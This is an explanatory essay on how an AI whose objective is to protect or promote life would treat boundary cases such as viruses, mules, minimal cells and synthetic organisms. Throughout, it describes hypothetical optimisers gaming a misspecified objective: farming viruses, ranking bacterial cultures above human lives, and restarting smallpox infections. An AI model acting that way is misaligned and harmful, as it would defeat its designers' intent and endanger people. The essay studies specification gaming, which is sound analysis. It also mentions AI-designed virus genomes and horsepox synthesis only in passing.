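# Boundary cases of life when an AI's objective is to protect or promote life

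## What a life objective is and which definitions it could use

A life objective is a goal for an artificial intelligence (AI) that scores outcomes by how much life, or how many kinds of life, they contain or preserve. Examples are "protect living things", "prevent extinctions" and "maximise the Earth's biomass". Whoever writes such a goal has to supply a test of what is alive and a counted unit, which is whatever the objective adds up, such as individuals, species, tonnes of living matter or years lived. Biologists and philosophers have never agreed on the test. Practically every definition counts dogs and oaks as alive, so the disagreement matters mainly for boundary cases, which some serious definitions include and others exclude. These cases include viruses, ecosystems, frozen seeds and computer programs that copy themselves.

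An AI that acts on a life objective can't leave boundary cases open the way a biologist can. It compares outcomes by their scores, and any score it gives a world full of viruses depends on whether it counts viruses as alive.

### Why strong optimisation finds the weak spot

According to *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), almost any autonomous agent consists of a specified goal and an algorithm that computes the best behaviour for that goal. An optimiser, in this sense, searches for the action that scores highest on its objective. What the designers meant doesn't affect the search unless they wrote it into the objective.

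Definitions of life that rely on thermodynamics are often criticised for counting crystals as alive. In a catalogue of nature, this mistake would produce one wrong entry. An optimiser using the same definition may find that crystals are by far the easiest living things to make, and then grow crystals. The harder it searches, the more likely it is to find whatever the definition wrongly includes. This pattern, in which a system scores well on an objective as written while defeating its purpose, is usually called specification gaming, and it can happen without malice or malfunction. For example, platforms that rank videos and posts by engagement wanted satisfied users, but their rankings helped spread clickbait.

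Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use content ranking to show why the problem can stay hidden at first. Their imaginary designer cares about the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is finite, so the model caps the sum of the four squared quantities at 100. The designer can measure revenue and engagement more easily than well-being, and so tells the system to maximise only those two. Total value rises for a while, so a tester who stopped the system early would report an improvement. It then levels off and falls as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being. The best allocation would put 5 into each quantity, for a total of 20. The system instead moves towards about 7.1 in each of the two it maximises and, if quantities can't fall below zero, nothing in the others, for a total of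 about 14.1.

A life objective can err by giving credit for something its designers would not have counted as life, as with the crystals (a false inclusion), or by giving no weight to something they would have wanted protected (a false exclusion).

### People who value life as such

Biocentrism is the ethical view that every living thing has a good of its own that deserves moral consideration, whether or not it is useful to humans or able to feel. Albert Schweitzer, the physician and theologian, equated being good with preserving and promoting life, and the philosopher Paul Taylor based a theory of environmental ethics on respect for living things in *Respect for Nature* (1986). Some authors focus on something larger than the individual organism. *Greening the Universe*, an essay in environmental philosophy, treats the whole living and evolving ecosphere as what a catastrophe would threaten.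 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has advocated an AI that cares about sentient life.

The chemist Michael Mautner came closest to writing a life objective that a machine could optimise. His paper *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* distinguishes biotic ethics, in which the basic pattern of organic life (genes coding for proteins that help copy those genes) has value, from panbiotic ethics, in which the aim is to have as much of that pattern as the universe can hold. Mautner then proposes maximising total biomass, B(t), integrated over the habitable lifetime of the universe and measured in kilogram-years. He estimates that the carbon-rich asteroids could support 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms of biomass, which over the Sun's remaining five billion years comes to 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years. He notes that the ultimate maximum would require turning all matter into biomass and making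 it last.

Mautner also thinks that the quality of future life matters and that people may wish to maximise conscious life in particular, but the integral includes neither consideration. A kilogram of bacteria counts as much as a kilogram of whale, so an optimiser using this formula would grow whichever living matter needs the fewest resources per kilogram-year. Mautner firmly holds that replacing humans with robots would eliminate biological life, however capable the robots, and that control should therefore stay with biological brains.

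Many people who speak of protecting life probably mean something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* notes that public debate often conflates the existence of life with its value, and that most people kill bacteria to keep clean without hesitation. A designer who cares about sentience or personhood should make that the objective instead, and then faces the separate problem of testing for it.

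### Three definitions, and a concept learned from examples

The appendix to *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) lists 135 published definitions of life, starting with the pathologist Rudolf Virchow's from 1855, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests there may be thousands in the full literature. Three of these definitions recur in nearly every discussion of boundary cases.

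Autopoiesis is the property of a system that continually produces its own parts and its own boundary. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term in the early 1970s, with the living cell as the model. A cell's chemical reactions make proteins and fats that keep the reactions going, and some of the products form its membrane. *What Is life?* compares such a system to the ship of Theseus, which remains the same ship while every plank is replaced. It also cites Heraclitus, who likened living things to a flame because both persist while matter and energy pass through them. But a flame isn't autopoietic, since it doesn't build a membrane or make its own fuel. Autopoiesis doesn't require reproduction, so a cell that never divides still counts as alive under this definition.

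In 2011 the geneticist Edward Trifonov derived a definition of life by counting the words in 123 published definitions, many of them in conflict, and sorting the vocabulary into nine groups, such as energy, matter, system, environment and reproduction. From these, as *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* recounts, he extracted the minimal definition that life is self-reproduction with variations, meaning copying with differences that pass to the copies. It doesn't mention metabolism, cells or chemistry. The physicist Sean Carroll objected in *Do I Not Live?* (2012) that he had no children and planned none, so he would not count as alive under this definition. Trifonov's method shows what people tend to write about when they define life, which is some evidence of what living things have in common, though not very strong evidence.

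NASA's working definition comes from the biochemist Gerald Joyce (1994): life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Each part does some work:

- "Self-sustaining" requires that the system keep itself going, which raises an immediate question about parasites.
- "Chemical" shuts out software and, on most readings, robots.
- "System" separates life from living material. On Gizmodo's reading, a blood cell is living tissue but is not, by itself, life.
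- "Capable of Darwinian evolution" demands heritable information, copied imperfectly, on which natural selection can act.

Some writers combine these ideas. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* cites Harold, who requires a system to be both autopoietic and capable of evolving by variation and natural selection. A life objective using this definition would give no weight to anything that fails either requirement, so it would wrongly include fewer things than either test alone but wrongly exclude more.

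A designer could also skip definitions and train a statistical model on thousands of examples labelled alive or not alive, so that the AI can extend the labels to new cases. Psychologists think that ordinary human concepts work somewhat like this. On the prototype view, people judge a thing by its resemblance to a typical member of the category; on the exemplar view, they judge it by its resemblance to particular members they remember. Neither view makes any single property necessary for membership. The closest written equivalent is a list of typical features, such as the eight criteria that Farmer and Belin selected in 1992 for the field of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes built in software, hardware or chemistry.

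A concept learned from examples is limited by those examples. All known organisms belong to one family with one biochemistry, and *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* observes that any empirical definition therefore describes life as we know it and may not cover life as it could be. Optimisation makes this worse, because a model that sorts ordinary animals and rocks correctly has not been trained on the things an optimiser would build to get a high score from it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes optimising against a learned reward model as, in effect, a shift away from the data the model was trained on. Researchers have already used learned measures of lifelikeness to search simulations. One proposed safeguard is the conservative concept, a simple rule that fits the known examples and admits as few other things as possible.

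### The mule

The standard hard case is the mule, the offspring of a horse and a donkey, which eats, grows, heals and dies but is almost always sterile. Mules count as alive under autopoiesis, and presumably under a learned concept too, since they look so much like horses. When applied to individual animals, Trifonov's formula and the NASA definition both exclude mules, neutered cats and most worker ants because they don't reproduce.

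The obvious repair is to say that populations evolve, and that individuals count as alive because they belong to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Emily Parke has noted that some definitions apply to collectives first and to individuals only derivatively. This still excludes mules, since a herd of mules has no descendants either. Counting whatever an evolving lineage produces would include mules, but it would also include birds' nests and cars. Each repair also changes what is counted. An objective that started out protecting animals now protects lineages, and it may allow any number of animals to be lost as long as the lineage continues.

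### Whether any definition could settle the matter

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for a definition of life. Carol Cleland, partly in work with the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba, compares defining life today to defining water before chemistry existed. Alchemists called nitric acid "strong water" and a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid "royal water", and it took atomic theory, rather than more careful wording, to show that neither was a kind of water. Cleland argues that biology lacks an equivalent theory of life, and she recommends tentative criteria instead of a definition, which might lead researchers to overlook unfamiliar organisms. The chemist Steven Benner likewise holds that any definition depends on a theory for its meaning.

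Edouard Machery's objection is more serious, because better science would not remove it. His paper *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life* poses a dilemma about whether "life" means the everyday concept or a scientific one. If it means the everyday concept, any checklist will have to discard many of people's judgements about what is alive. Psychologists have almost unanimously given up the idea that everyday concepts are definitions, partly because people classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than odd ones, which a checklist of necessary conditions would not explain. If "life" means a scientific concept, there are too many such concepts to choose from. Researchers on the origin of life want a permissive definition that includes things simpler than cells, while builders of artificial life need a demanding one, because otherwise their claim to have created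 life would be unimpressive. Machery sees no reason to expect these fields to converge, or ethics to converge with any of them.

*Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* calls this scepticism surprising and says the sceptics seem to ignore the synthetic theory of evolution, which it says is surely a mature theory about living things. That is a fair answer to Cleland's comparison with alchemy, but a weaker answer to Machery, because specialists who accept a mature theory of evolution can still want different definitions for different purposes.

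Machery concedes that any scientific definition would agree with common sense on nearly all the clear cases, counting dogs, fish and plants as alive and rocks and cars as not alive. That is reassuring for working scientists, because most of their work concerns clear cases. It is much less reassuring for the designer of a life objective, because an optimiser selects whatever scores highest, and clear cases of life may take more resources to protect or promote than borderline ones.

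A designer can simply choose a definition of life. Mautner calls the question of what life is a matter of judgement rather than science. Physicians treated death this way when they adopted whole-brain death as a working criterion after decades of debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the shared understanding of death had changed, though the facts had not. Brack (2025), in *Reflections on Keywords*, suggests listing the capabilities that life requires instead of forcing it into a rigid framework. Choosing a definition settles what the AI will count as life, but it doesn't prevent false inclusions and false exclusions, because those depend on what the designers would have wanted.

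### What one wrong entry costs

A small calculation shows how much damage a single mistake can do, and it applies to every boundary case. Let an agent choose how many units nᵢ to create or keep in each class i of things that pass its test for life. Each unit adds a weight wᵢ to the score and costs cᵢ out of a total budget B of matter, energy or land. The agent's problem is

maximise Σ wᵢnᵢ subject to Σ cᵢnᵢ ≤ B.

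Write bᵢ = cᵢnᵢ for the amount spent on class i. The score then equals Σ (wᵢ/cᵢ)bᵢ, so each unit of budget that goes to class i earns wᵢ/cᵢ, however much that class has already received. Moving budget from a class with a lower ratio to the class with the highest ratio always raises the score, and the agent stops only when there is nothing left to move. Everything goes to one class. (In a tie, the agent is indifferent among the tied classes.)

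Suppose two classes have equal weight, w = 1. One is forest, which costs 100 per unit. The other is a self-copying computer program, which passes the test for life and costs one millionth. Forest earns 0.01 points per unit of budget and programs earn a million, a hundred million times as much. With a budget of 1,000, the agent makes a billion programs and keeps no forest, though it could have kept ten units. Lowering the programs' weight is a weak remedy, because the agent chooses forest only if that weight is below one hundred-millionth, and this threshold falls a thousandfold if programs later become a thousand times cheaper.

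Now suppose that returns diminish, so that each further unit in a class adds less than the one before. A convenient way to write this is

maximise Σ wᵢ log nᵢ subject to Σ cᵢnᵢ = B.

At the best allocation the last unit of budget must earn the same in every class, or the agent could gain by shifting it. One more unit of class i adds wᵢ/nᵢ to the score and costs cᵢ, so wᵢ/(cᵢnᵢ) must equal some common value λ. That gives cᵢnᵢ = wᵢ/λ. Summing over all classes, B = W/λ, where W is the sum of the weights, and therefore

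cᵢnᵢ = B · wᵢ/W.

Each class receives a share of the budget equal to its share of the total weight, regardless of cost. There are still absurdly many programs, but their low cost no longer increases their share.

| Objective, with a budget of 1,000 | Spent on forest | Forest units | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only forest counts | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Both count, constant returns | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |
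| Both count, diminishing returns | 500 | 5 | 500,000,000 |

The false inclusion now leads to the loss of half the forest instead of all of it, and a smaller weight on programs would shrink the loss in proportion. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) argues that betting everything on a single proxy can nevertheless be optimal. If the result looks like a disaster, that is because the reward function omits something we know about our values, such as diminishing returns.

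Diminishing returns fit poorly with the ethics that motivated the life objective, though, because a biocentrist who thinks that every organism has its own good has no obvious reason to value the billionth organism less than the first. The bound also depends on who defines the classes. If the agent can pass off its programs as 99 separate kinds of life, each with weight 1, forest receives one hundredth of the budget, which buys a tenth of a unit. And because log n falls without limit as n approaches zero, the agent must fund every class on its list, however silly, including those that do not exist yet. With log(1 + n) instead, the agent no longer has to fund every class, but the split depends slightly on costs again. With the same numbers, forest gets 450 of the budget and programs get 550.

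The logarithm does not help against false exclusion. A thing that fails the test has weight zero, so its share, wᵢ/W, is zero whether or not returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general version. In their model, the designer values several attributes of the world, the agent's objective mentions only some of them, and all of them draw on limited resources. If the agent's optimisation settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher. The proof requires only that the objective increase with each attribute it mentions, as the logarithmic score does.

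Anything the test excludes is therefore raw material for the optimiser. If the test had excluded the forest and included the programs, the optimiser could have used the land and energy from a stand of trees, equal to 100 units of budget, to run another hundred million programs. The theorem assumes that more of one attribute always leaves less room for the others, but this is often false of living things because they support each other. Soil bacteria, for example, would survive under an objective that counts only trees, as long as the optimiser had no way to feed the trees with fewer resources.

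## Viruses and bacteria

A virus particle consists of DNA or RNA in a protein coat, sometimes with a fatty envelope around it. Outside a cell it doesn't eat, grow or repair itself, and in 1935 the chemist Wendell Stanley crystallised one kind as if it were a salt. Inside a suitable cell, the virus's genes redirect the cell's machinery to build new particles from the cell's materials. Many viruses then burst the cell and spread to others.

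Trifonov's definition of life as self-reproduction with variations seems to include viruses. They multiply with copying errors that later copies inherit, which is partly why influenza vaccines need regular updating. But it is doubtful that viruses reproduce themselves, since the host cell does nearly all the work of reproduction.

Defining life as autopoiesis excludes viruses, because an autopoietic system has to produce its own parts and its own boundary. A virus particle outside a cell produces nothing. Inside a cell, the host's ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, make the virus's proteins, including those that assemble into its coat.

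The NASA definition is harder to apply. A virus is chemical and capable of Darwinian evolution, so whether it counts as alive depends on what "self-sustaining" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that the definition "might include viruses while excluding mules", and it points out elsewhere that parasites are alive without being self-sustaining. If dependence on other organisms disqualifies a thing, tapeworms aren't alive either. Strictly, neither are humans, who can't make nine of the amino acids they need and must get them from food. If dependence is allowed, a virus seems to qualify. A designer could set a limit on how much dependence is allowed, but the definition doesn't supply one.

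Some biologists think virus particles are alive, and others think they aren't. The encyclopedia also describes a third view, citing the biologist Patrick Forterre, that a virus is alive only inside an infected cell and the free particle is like a seed. A model trained on labelled examples would learn whichever view its labellers held.

### Organisms that narrow the gap

Size used to separate viruses from cells fairly well. Then, in 2003, biologists realised that a supposed bacterium from a cooling tower in Bradford was a giant virus, now called mimivirus. Cockerill (2026) reports in *Microbe Discovered With One of The Smallest Genomes on Record* that the largest known virus genomes run to 2.5 million base pairs (the paired chemical letters of DNA). Some giant viruses carry genes for parts of the protein-making machinery, though no known virus builds its own ribosomes.

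In 2025 a team led by Takuro Nakayama at the University of Tsukuba narrowed the gap between viruses and cells by describing an archaeon with a genome of just 238,000 base pairs. Archaea are single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but have a separate evolutionary history, and the smallest archaeal genome known until then had 490,000 base pairs. The team found the circular genome while sequencing all the DNA that came with a single plankton cell from the Pacific. Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025) recounts that they first suspected a software error, but other sequencing technologies and assembly programs all produced the same circle. They named the organism *Sukunaarchaeum mirabile*, after a very small Shinto deity.

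According to Cliffipedia's *Candidatus Sukunaarchaeum mirabile*, the team found that the organism's genome encodes 189 proteins. Of these, 134 resemble proteins of known function, and all but five of those 134 are involved in replicating the genome. Four of the five probably take in molecules from the host. The team found almost no genes for making nutrients or energy, so *Sukunaarchaeum* is presumably a parasite. However, it has its own ribosomes, which Nakayama regards as a fundamental difference between it and any virus.

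*Sukunaarchaeum* fits Trifonov's definition better than viruses do. It perhaps half meets the criterion of autopoiesis, since it builds its own proteins but apparently can't make the fats for a membrane. The NASA definition is again hard to apply because it requires life to be "self-sustaining". Thorsten Allers, a molecular biologist who worked on the study, told reporters that the key to defining life is whether something can replicate itself autonomously, and he counts *Sukunaarchaeum* as a living cell. But a cell that has to import nearly every ingredient is autonomous only in a limited sense. Cockerill notes that the version published in *Current Biology* in October 2026 dropped the preprint's comparison with viruses.

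These classifications are provisional because nobody has yet seen the organism under a microscope. The microbial ecologist Puri López-García told Quanta Magazine that some of the unidentified genes might be metabolic genes that have evolved beyond recognition, though the magazine calls this a slim possibility.

The bacterium *Sulcia*, which lives inside leafhoppers, has almost the same number of protein-coding genes as *Sukunaarchaeum* but nearly opposite abilities. *Stable nutritional endosymbiosis across cryptic diversity of a leafhopper species complex* reports 193 protein-coding genes in the strains it examined. Forty-three of them make amino acids for the insect, and only three deal with copying and repairing DNA. *Sulcia* therefore fits a definition of life based on metabolism better than *Sukunaarchaeum* does, but fits one based on copying less well.

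A designer might use ribosomes as the test, which would include both of these organisms and exclude every known virus, however large. But mitochondria, the energy-producing compartments inside animal and plant cells, have ribosomes too. They descend from free-living bacteria, and a human body contains quadrillions of them. An agent using this test to count individuals would assign most of a person's value to their mitochondria. The designer could also require that a thing copy its genome with its own genes, which would exclude mitochondria but put *Sulcia* in doubt.

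### What to add up

Even a perfect boundary between living and nonliving things would leave open which unit to count, such as biomass or species. The biomass figures in the table below come from *The Biomass Distribution on Earth*, a 2018 census by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo. The species figures are rounded counts of the species taxonomists have named so far.

| | Individuals | Biomass (billion tonnes of carbon) | Named species |
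|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 10³¹ | 0.2 | over 14,000 |
| Bacteria | about 10³⁰, with archaea | 70 | over 20,000 |
| Plants | 3 × 10¹² trees, plus smaller plants | 450 | over 350,000 |
| Humans | 8 × 10⁹ | 0.06 | 1 |

Viruses rank first by number of individuals and third by biomass. Plants rank first by biomass and number of named species. Humans rank last in every column, and viruses have about three times their total biomass.

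Some of these numbers are uncertain. *Viral information* estimates the total number of viruses by multiplying roughly 10³⁰ microbes by an average of ten viruses each. That total may be too low. *An Improved Method for Extracting Viruses From Sediment* reports that a better technique raised the count in seabed samples by a factor of 2 to 10 in the South Pacific and 80 to 350 off the coast of Japan. By some estimates, about half of all viruses are in such sediments.

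Wood is another boundary case, because much of a tree trunk consists of dead cells. Plants' lead over bacteria can depend on whether it counts as living. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* treats 90% of plant carbon as non-living wood, which leaves 45 billion tonnes of living plant carbon, less than the figure for bacteria. *The Woody Planet* puts wood at 70% of plant biomass, which leaves 135 billion tonnes and keeps plants ahead. An agent told to maximise biomass would have reason to grow timber if wood counts, and might prefer microbes if it doesn't.

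Counting species makes the uncertainty much worse. *Biodiversity restated* cites an earlier range of 10⁶ to 10²³ kinds of bacteria and archaea, then proposes 2.1 × 10²⁴ for soil alone. If there are about 10³⁰ microbes in the world, that means fewer than 500,000 cells per kind, about as many bacteria as live in half a millilitre of rich seawater. An agent that believed this estimate would have to allow that digging a ditch could cause a mass extinction. The uncertainty arises partly because biologists often sort microbes into kinds by DNA similarity, so the total depends on the cut-off they choose.

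A designer who wanted humans to rank higher could choose a unit that favours them, such as biomass movement. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* calculates this by multiplying the mass of living things by the distance they travel. Humans total roughly 4,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, and bacteria total far less than 50 billion. But such a unit can still be easy to exploit. A satellite in low orbit covers about 240 million kilometres a year, so some 17,000 tonnes of algae in orbit would match humanity's total.

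### Cheap ways to score

If the objective counts individuals and includes viruses, an agent gains by infecting bacteria. An infected bacterium typically releases on the order of a hundred virus particles when it bursts, so the agent loses one point and gains about a hundred. It would do best to keep a breeding stock of bacteria, infect the surplus, and store the particles in the cold, where many bacterial viruses last for years. Infecting every bacterium at once would leave no hosts for the viruses to multiply in.

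Larger organisms fare worse. Dividing the biomass figures in the table by the numbers of individuals gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ grams of carbon per virus particle and 7.5 kilograms per person, so one person contains enough carbon for nearly 4 × 10²⁰ particles. By the budget argument of the previous section, if carbon were the only constraint, a designer who wanted the agent to prefer people would have to make the objective give each particle less than about 3 × 10⁻²¹ of the weight it gives a person.

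Forterre's position stops the virus farm more neatly. If an infected cell counts as one living thing and free virus particles count as nothing, the agent gains nothing by infecting a bacterium and soon loses a point.

It doesn't help humans much, though, and neither does excluding viruses altogether. A litre of well-fed bacterial culture contains about 10¹² cells, more than a hundred times the number of people alive. Anyone with a flask, some broth and a warm room can grow one overnight. An agent that counted individual organisms would rank growing that litre above saving every human life.

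The bacteria in human bodies would give the agent some reason to protect people. Each person carries around 38 trillion bacteria, mostly in the gut, so the agent would count each person as 38 trillion and one organisms. Humanity and its bacteria would total about 3 × 10²³, as many as in 300 billion litres of culture, or a third of a cubic kilometre. But this would protect people only while they were a competitive way to maintain bacteria, and 38 litres of culture holds as many bacteria as a person and needs much less care.

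Changing the unit to biomass removes the reason to farm viruses, because most of a burst bacterium's material becomes debris rather than new viruses. The agent would still have no reason to prefer a person to an equal mass of bacteria. Changing the unit to species protects the last members of each species but gives the agent little reason to protect more than a safe breeding population. It also rewards creating new species, and an agent could probably create virus species faster than conservationists could save other species. Viruses evolve quickly, committees decide where one virus species ends and another begins, and AI models can already design working virus genomes.

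### Smallpox and rinderpest

A designer might try to block these trades with a rule that no existing kind of life may disappear. If viruses are alive, people have deliberately broken that rule twice, by eradicating smallpox and rinderpest.

Smallpox infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people in 1967 and killed about two million of them. The virus had no animal host, so vaccination could eliminate it, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Rinderpest, a disease of cattle and their relatives, destroyed most of the herds across large parts of Africa in the 1890s. International agencies declared it eradicated in 2011. Very few people think either eradication campaign was a mistake.

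An agent that counted species, and counted viruses among them, would have opposed both. Smallpox was never going to make humans extinct, so two million deaths a year would not affect the count, while eradication would reduce it by one. This false inclusion would clearly have harmed people, and the no-disappearance rule would have made it worse by turning the agent's preference against eradication into a prohibition.

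An agent counting individuals, viruses included, would also have objected to the smallpox campaign, but growing other viruses would easily have satisfied it. Suppose each patient produced a trillion particles. Fifteen million patients a year would then produce 1.5 × 10¹⁹. A litre of infected bacterial culture yields about 10¹⁴ particles, so 150,000 litres, the capacity of one large industrial fermenter, would replace the entire annual output of smallpox.

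An AI that measured life by biomass would have recommended eradication whether or not it thought viruses were alive, because the particles weigh almost nothing compared with people and cattle. The case is especially clear for rinderpest, because vaccinating cattle around the Serengeti also freed the wildebeest from the disease. Their numbers rose from about 250,000 in the early 1960s to over a million by the late 1970s. The wildebeest ate the long grass that had fuelled fires, so more trees survived.

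Excluding viruses from the definition of life gives the right answer on smallpox under all three units, or at least removes the objection to eradication, but most supporters of eradication have a different reason for wanting it. Health agencies have nearly eradicated Guinea worm, a parasite that infected about 3.5 million people a year in the mid-1980s and caused 15 reported human cases in 2024. The worm is an animal, and no serious definition of life excludes it, except perhaps one that requires strict self-sufficiency. People want it gone because of what it does to its hosts. An AI with a life objective that permitted smallpox eradication only because viruses didn't count as alive would still have no sensible way to decide what to do about the worm.

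Excluding viruses can also lead an agent to do harm. An agent that counts bacteria but not viruses might try to eradicate the viruses that infect bacteria, because they kill bacteria on an enormous scale. Yet these viruses release nutrients that other microbes live on, and they keep any one strain of bacteria from taking over. A well-informed agent would spare them while they benefited whatever it counted, but it would stop protecting them if it found a more efficient way to provide the same benefits.

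A narrower question is whether to destroy the remaining stocks of live smallpox virus, which two laboratories officially hold, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia. In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended destroying them in 1999, and it has put the decision off ever since. Those who want to keep the stocks say that researchers need live virus to test drugs and vaccines in case smallpox returns. Those who want them destroyed point to the risk of an escape. In 1978, after natural transmission had ended, a medical photographer named Janet Parker died of smallpox in Birmingham, where she worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory. A Canadian team's rebuilding of the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA gives both sides an argument. If scientists can remake smallpox, they don't need to store it, but someone hostile could remake it too, which strengthens the case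 for having tested drugs ready.

An agent that gave viruses no weight would have to decide, as the Assembly does, whether the research is worth the risk to people. An agent that counted virus species would side with those who want to keep the stocks. Because a species kept in only two freezers could easily be lost, the agent would also aim to store copies in many more places, and each extra copy would increase the chance of escape. If it also held that a frozen particle isn't alive, it would count smallpox as already extinct and have a reason to start infecting people again.

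## Synthetic cells and mirror-image bacteria

Biologists can now strip a bacterium down to little more than the genes it needs, and they have begun to assemble cell-like things from parts. An agent with a life objective might do the same, and it could then design an organism to suit its test for life instead of having to choose among those that already exist.

### What biologists have made

In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with close to the smallest set of genes that can keep a cell growing in the laboratory. Its makers started from syn1.0, a cell with a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, which infects goats. According to *Trimming the genomic fat*, they removed 428 genes and about half the genome, which left 531,000 base pairs. That is more than twice the size of *Sukunaarchaeum*'s genome, but unlike *Sukunaarchaeum*, syn3.0 doesn't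 need a host. It has roughly 473 genes, by the count in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, and divides about every three hours, compared with one hour for syn1.0.

The cell could still evolve after losing so many genes. Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a minimal cell*, compared a slightly modified version of syn3.0 with the fuller cell it came from. The deletions had reduced its fitness by more than half, but it regained the loss within 2,000 generations. The modified cell's mutation rate was as high as the fuller cell's, and higher than any recorded for other bacteria.

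Xenobots are clumps of frog cells, less than a millimetre across, that swim around a dish. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* points out that they have the standard frog genome, which would normally produce a tadpole. When researchers supply loose stem cells, the xenobots push them into piles, and some piles develop into new xenobots that *Mind the matter* describes as similar in form and abilities. Their makers call this kinematic self-replication, but the new xenobot gets its genes from the loose cells and inherits none from the xenobot that gathered them. The makers don't agree on what a xenobot is. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, one defines it as a kind of proto-organism, another as "a particular set of trajectories through frog attractor space", and Blackiston avoids the word.

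In September 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI models to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses.

The newest of these creations is SpudCell, which Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their colleagues at the University of Minnesota announced in July 2026, in a preprint that had not yet passed peer review. They assembled it from nonliving ingredients, including a genome of 90,000 base pairs (Eisberg, 2026, *SpudCell*). It feeds, grows, copies its DNA and divides about every 12 hours, but Adamala called it "an incredibly wimpy organism" (Hunt, 2026, *Scientists say they have built a cell from scratch*). It can't make ribosomes, so the researchers supply ribosomes from the bacterium *E. coli*. They also supply fats and nutrients. After five rounds of division the cells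 falter, and only about 30% still have the full genome, according to Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* If the rate of loss is constant, the share of cells with the full genome falls by about a fifth each round and would be below 10% after ten rounds.

| | Autopoiesis | Self-reproduction with variation | NASA definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| syn3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a cell on a rich laboratory diet is self-sustaining |
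| Xenobot | Partly: it heals itself but can't feed | No: its copies don't inherit its genes | No, for the same reason |
| AI-designed phage | No | Arguable, as for any virus | Depends on "self-sustaining" |
| SpudCell | No: it needs supplies of ribosomes and membrane | Arguable, for about five generations | No |

An optimiser using Trifonov's formula could reasonably count SpudCells as alive, at least until they broke down. The formula doesn't depend on where a thing gets its ribosomes, and SpudCell's makers report that selection can act on it. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in stating that SpudCell is not alive by any definition.

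### Whether a made thing has a good of its own

Biocentrists have to ask whether syn3.0 has a good of its own. A common explanation is that a tree has a good of its own because natural selection gives its parts purposes. Roots absorb water because ancestors whose roots did so left more descendants, so absorbing water is their purpose. Whatever helps the tree's parts serve their purposes is good for the tree.

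The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued in 2013 that this explanation applies to far more than trees. A chef's knife has a curved blade because designers selected blades that rock while cutting. If a history of selection gives a thing purposes, and having purposes gives it a good of its own, then rust is bad for the knife itself and not only for the cook.

A biocentrist can't answer just by saying that the tree is alive and the knife isn't, because the argument was supposed to explain why being alive makes the difference. Nor is it enough to say that people made the knife for their own use, because people also bred sheep for wool, and a broken leg is still bad for the sheep. Basl and Sandler therefore accept that artefacts have a good of their own. As Moosavi explains in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Basl adds that interests of this kind generally carry no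 moral weight, in knives or in trees, and concludes that biocentrism is false. A biocentrist who rejects that conclusion but still relies on selected purposes has to explain why an AI protecting trees shouldn't also protect knives.

Gary Varner replies that only functions acquired through natural selection give something a good of its own. This excludes knives, but syn3.0 has a stronger claim than one might expect, because the genes its makers kept had acquired their functions through natural selection in ordinary bacteria. On this account, a cell with entirely new genes would have no good of its own, even if it behaved just like syn3.0. Holm rejects Varner's account for this reason in *Biological interests, normative functions, and synthetic biology*.

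The exclusion might not last long. If Moger-Reischer and colleagues had started with a cell whose genes were all new, 2,000 generations of competition would have given its descendants mutations that spread by natural selection. On Varner's account, those descendants would have acquired interests after less than a year in a flask. An agent could put every organism it designed through the same process. The reply may also fail to exclude minerals, because the philosopher Mark Bedau has argued that populations of clay crystals can meet the conditions for natural selection.

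Some environmental ethicists value naturalness itself, a tradition that Preston's *Synthetic Biology* traces to Aldo Leopold and Holmes Rolston. Naturalness may be a reason to value wild bacteria more than syn3.0, but some things might still be bad for syn3.0.

Holm prefers an account based on self-maintenance. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping sustains the body, and the body sustains the heart. On this account, syn3.0 has a good of its own regardless of its history, because its proteins help rebuild the cell that makes them. A knife has no good of its own, because cutting doesn't help maintain the knife.

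Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, objects that some non-biological things also meet the self-maintenance criterion. Flames and hurricanes are the usual examples. Bedau's example is a stick in a river, pinned against a rock by the backwash the stick creates. Defenders of the criterion add requirements, such as having several distinct parts that each help maintain the whole. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, requires a system to control its own processes as well as produce its parts. This excludes the stick, but syn3.0 probably meets the requirement less well than a wild bacterium does, because its makers removed genes it didn't need in steady, nutrient-rich conditions, and much of a bacterium's control machinery exists to cope with change.

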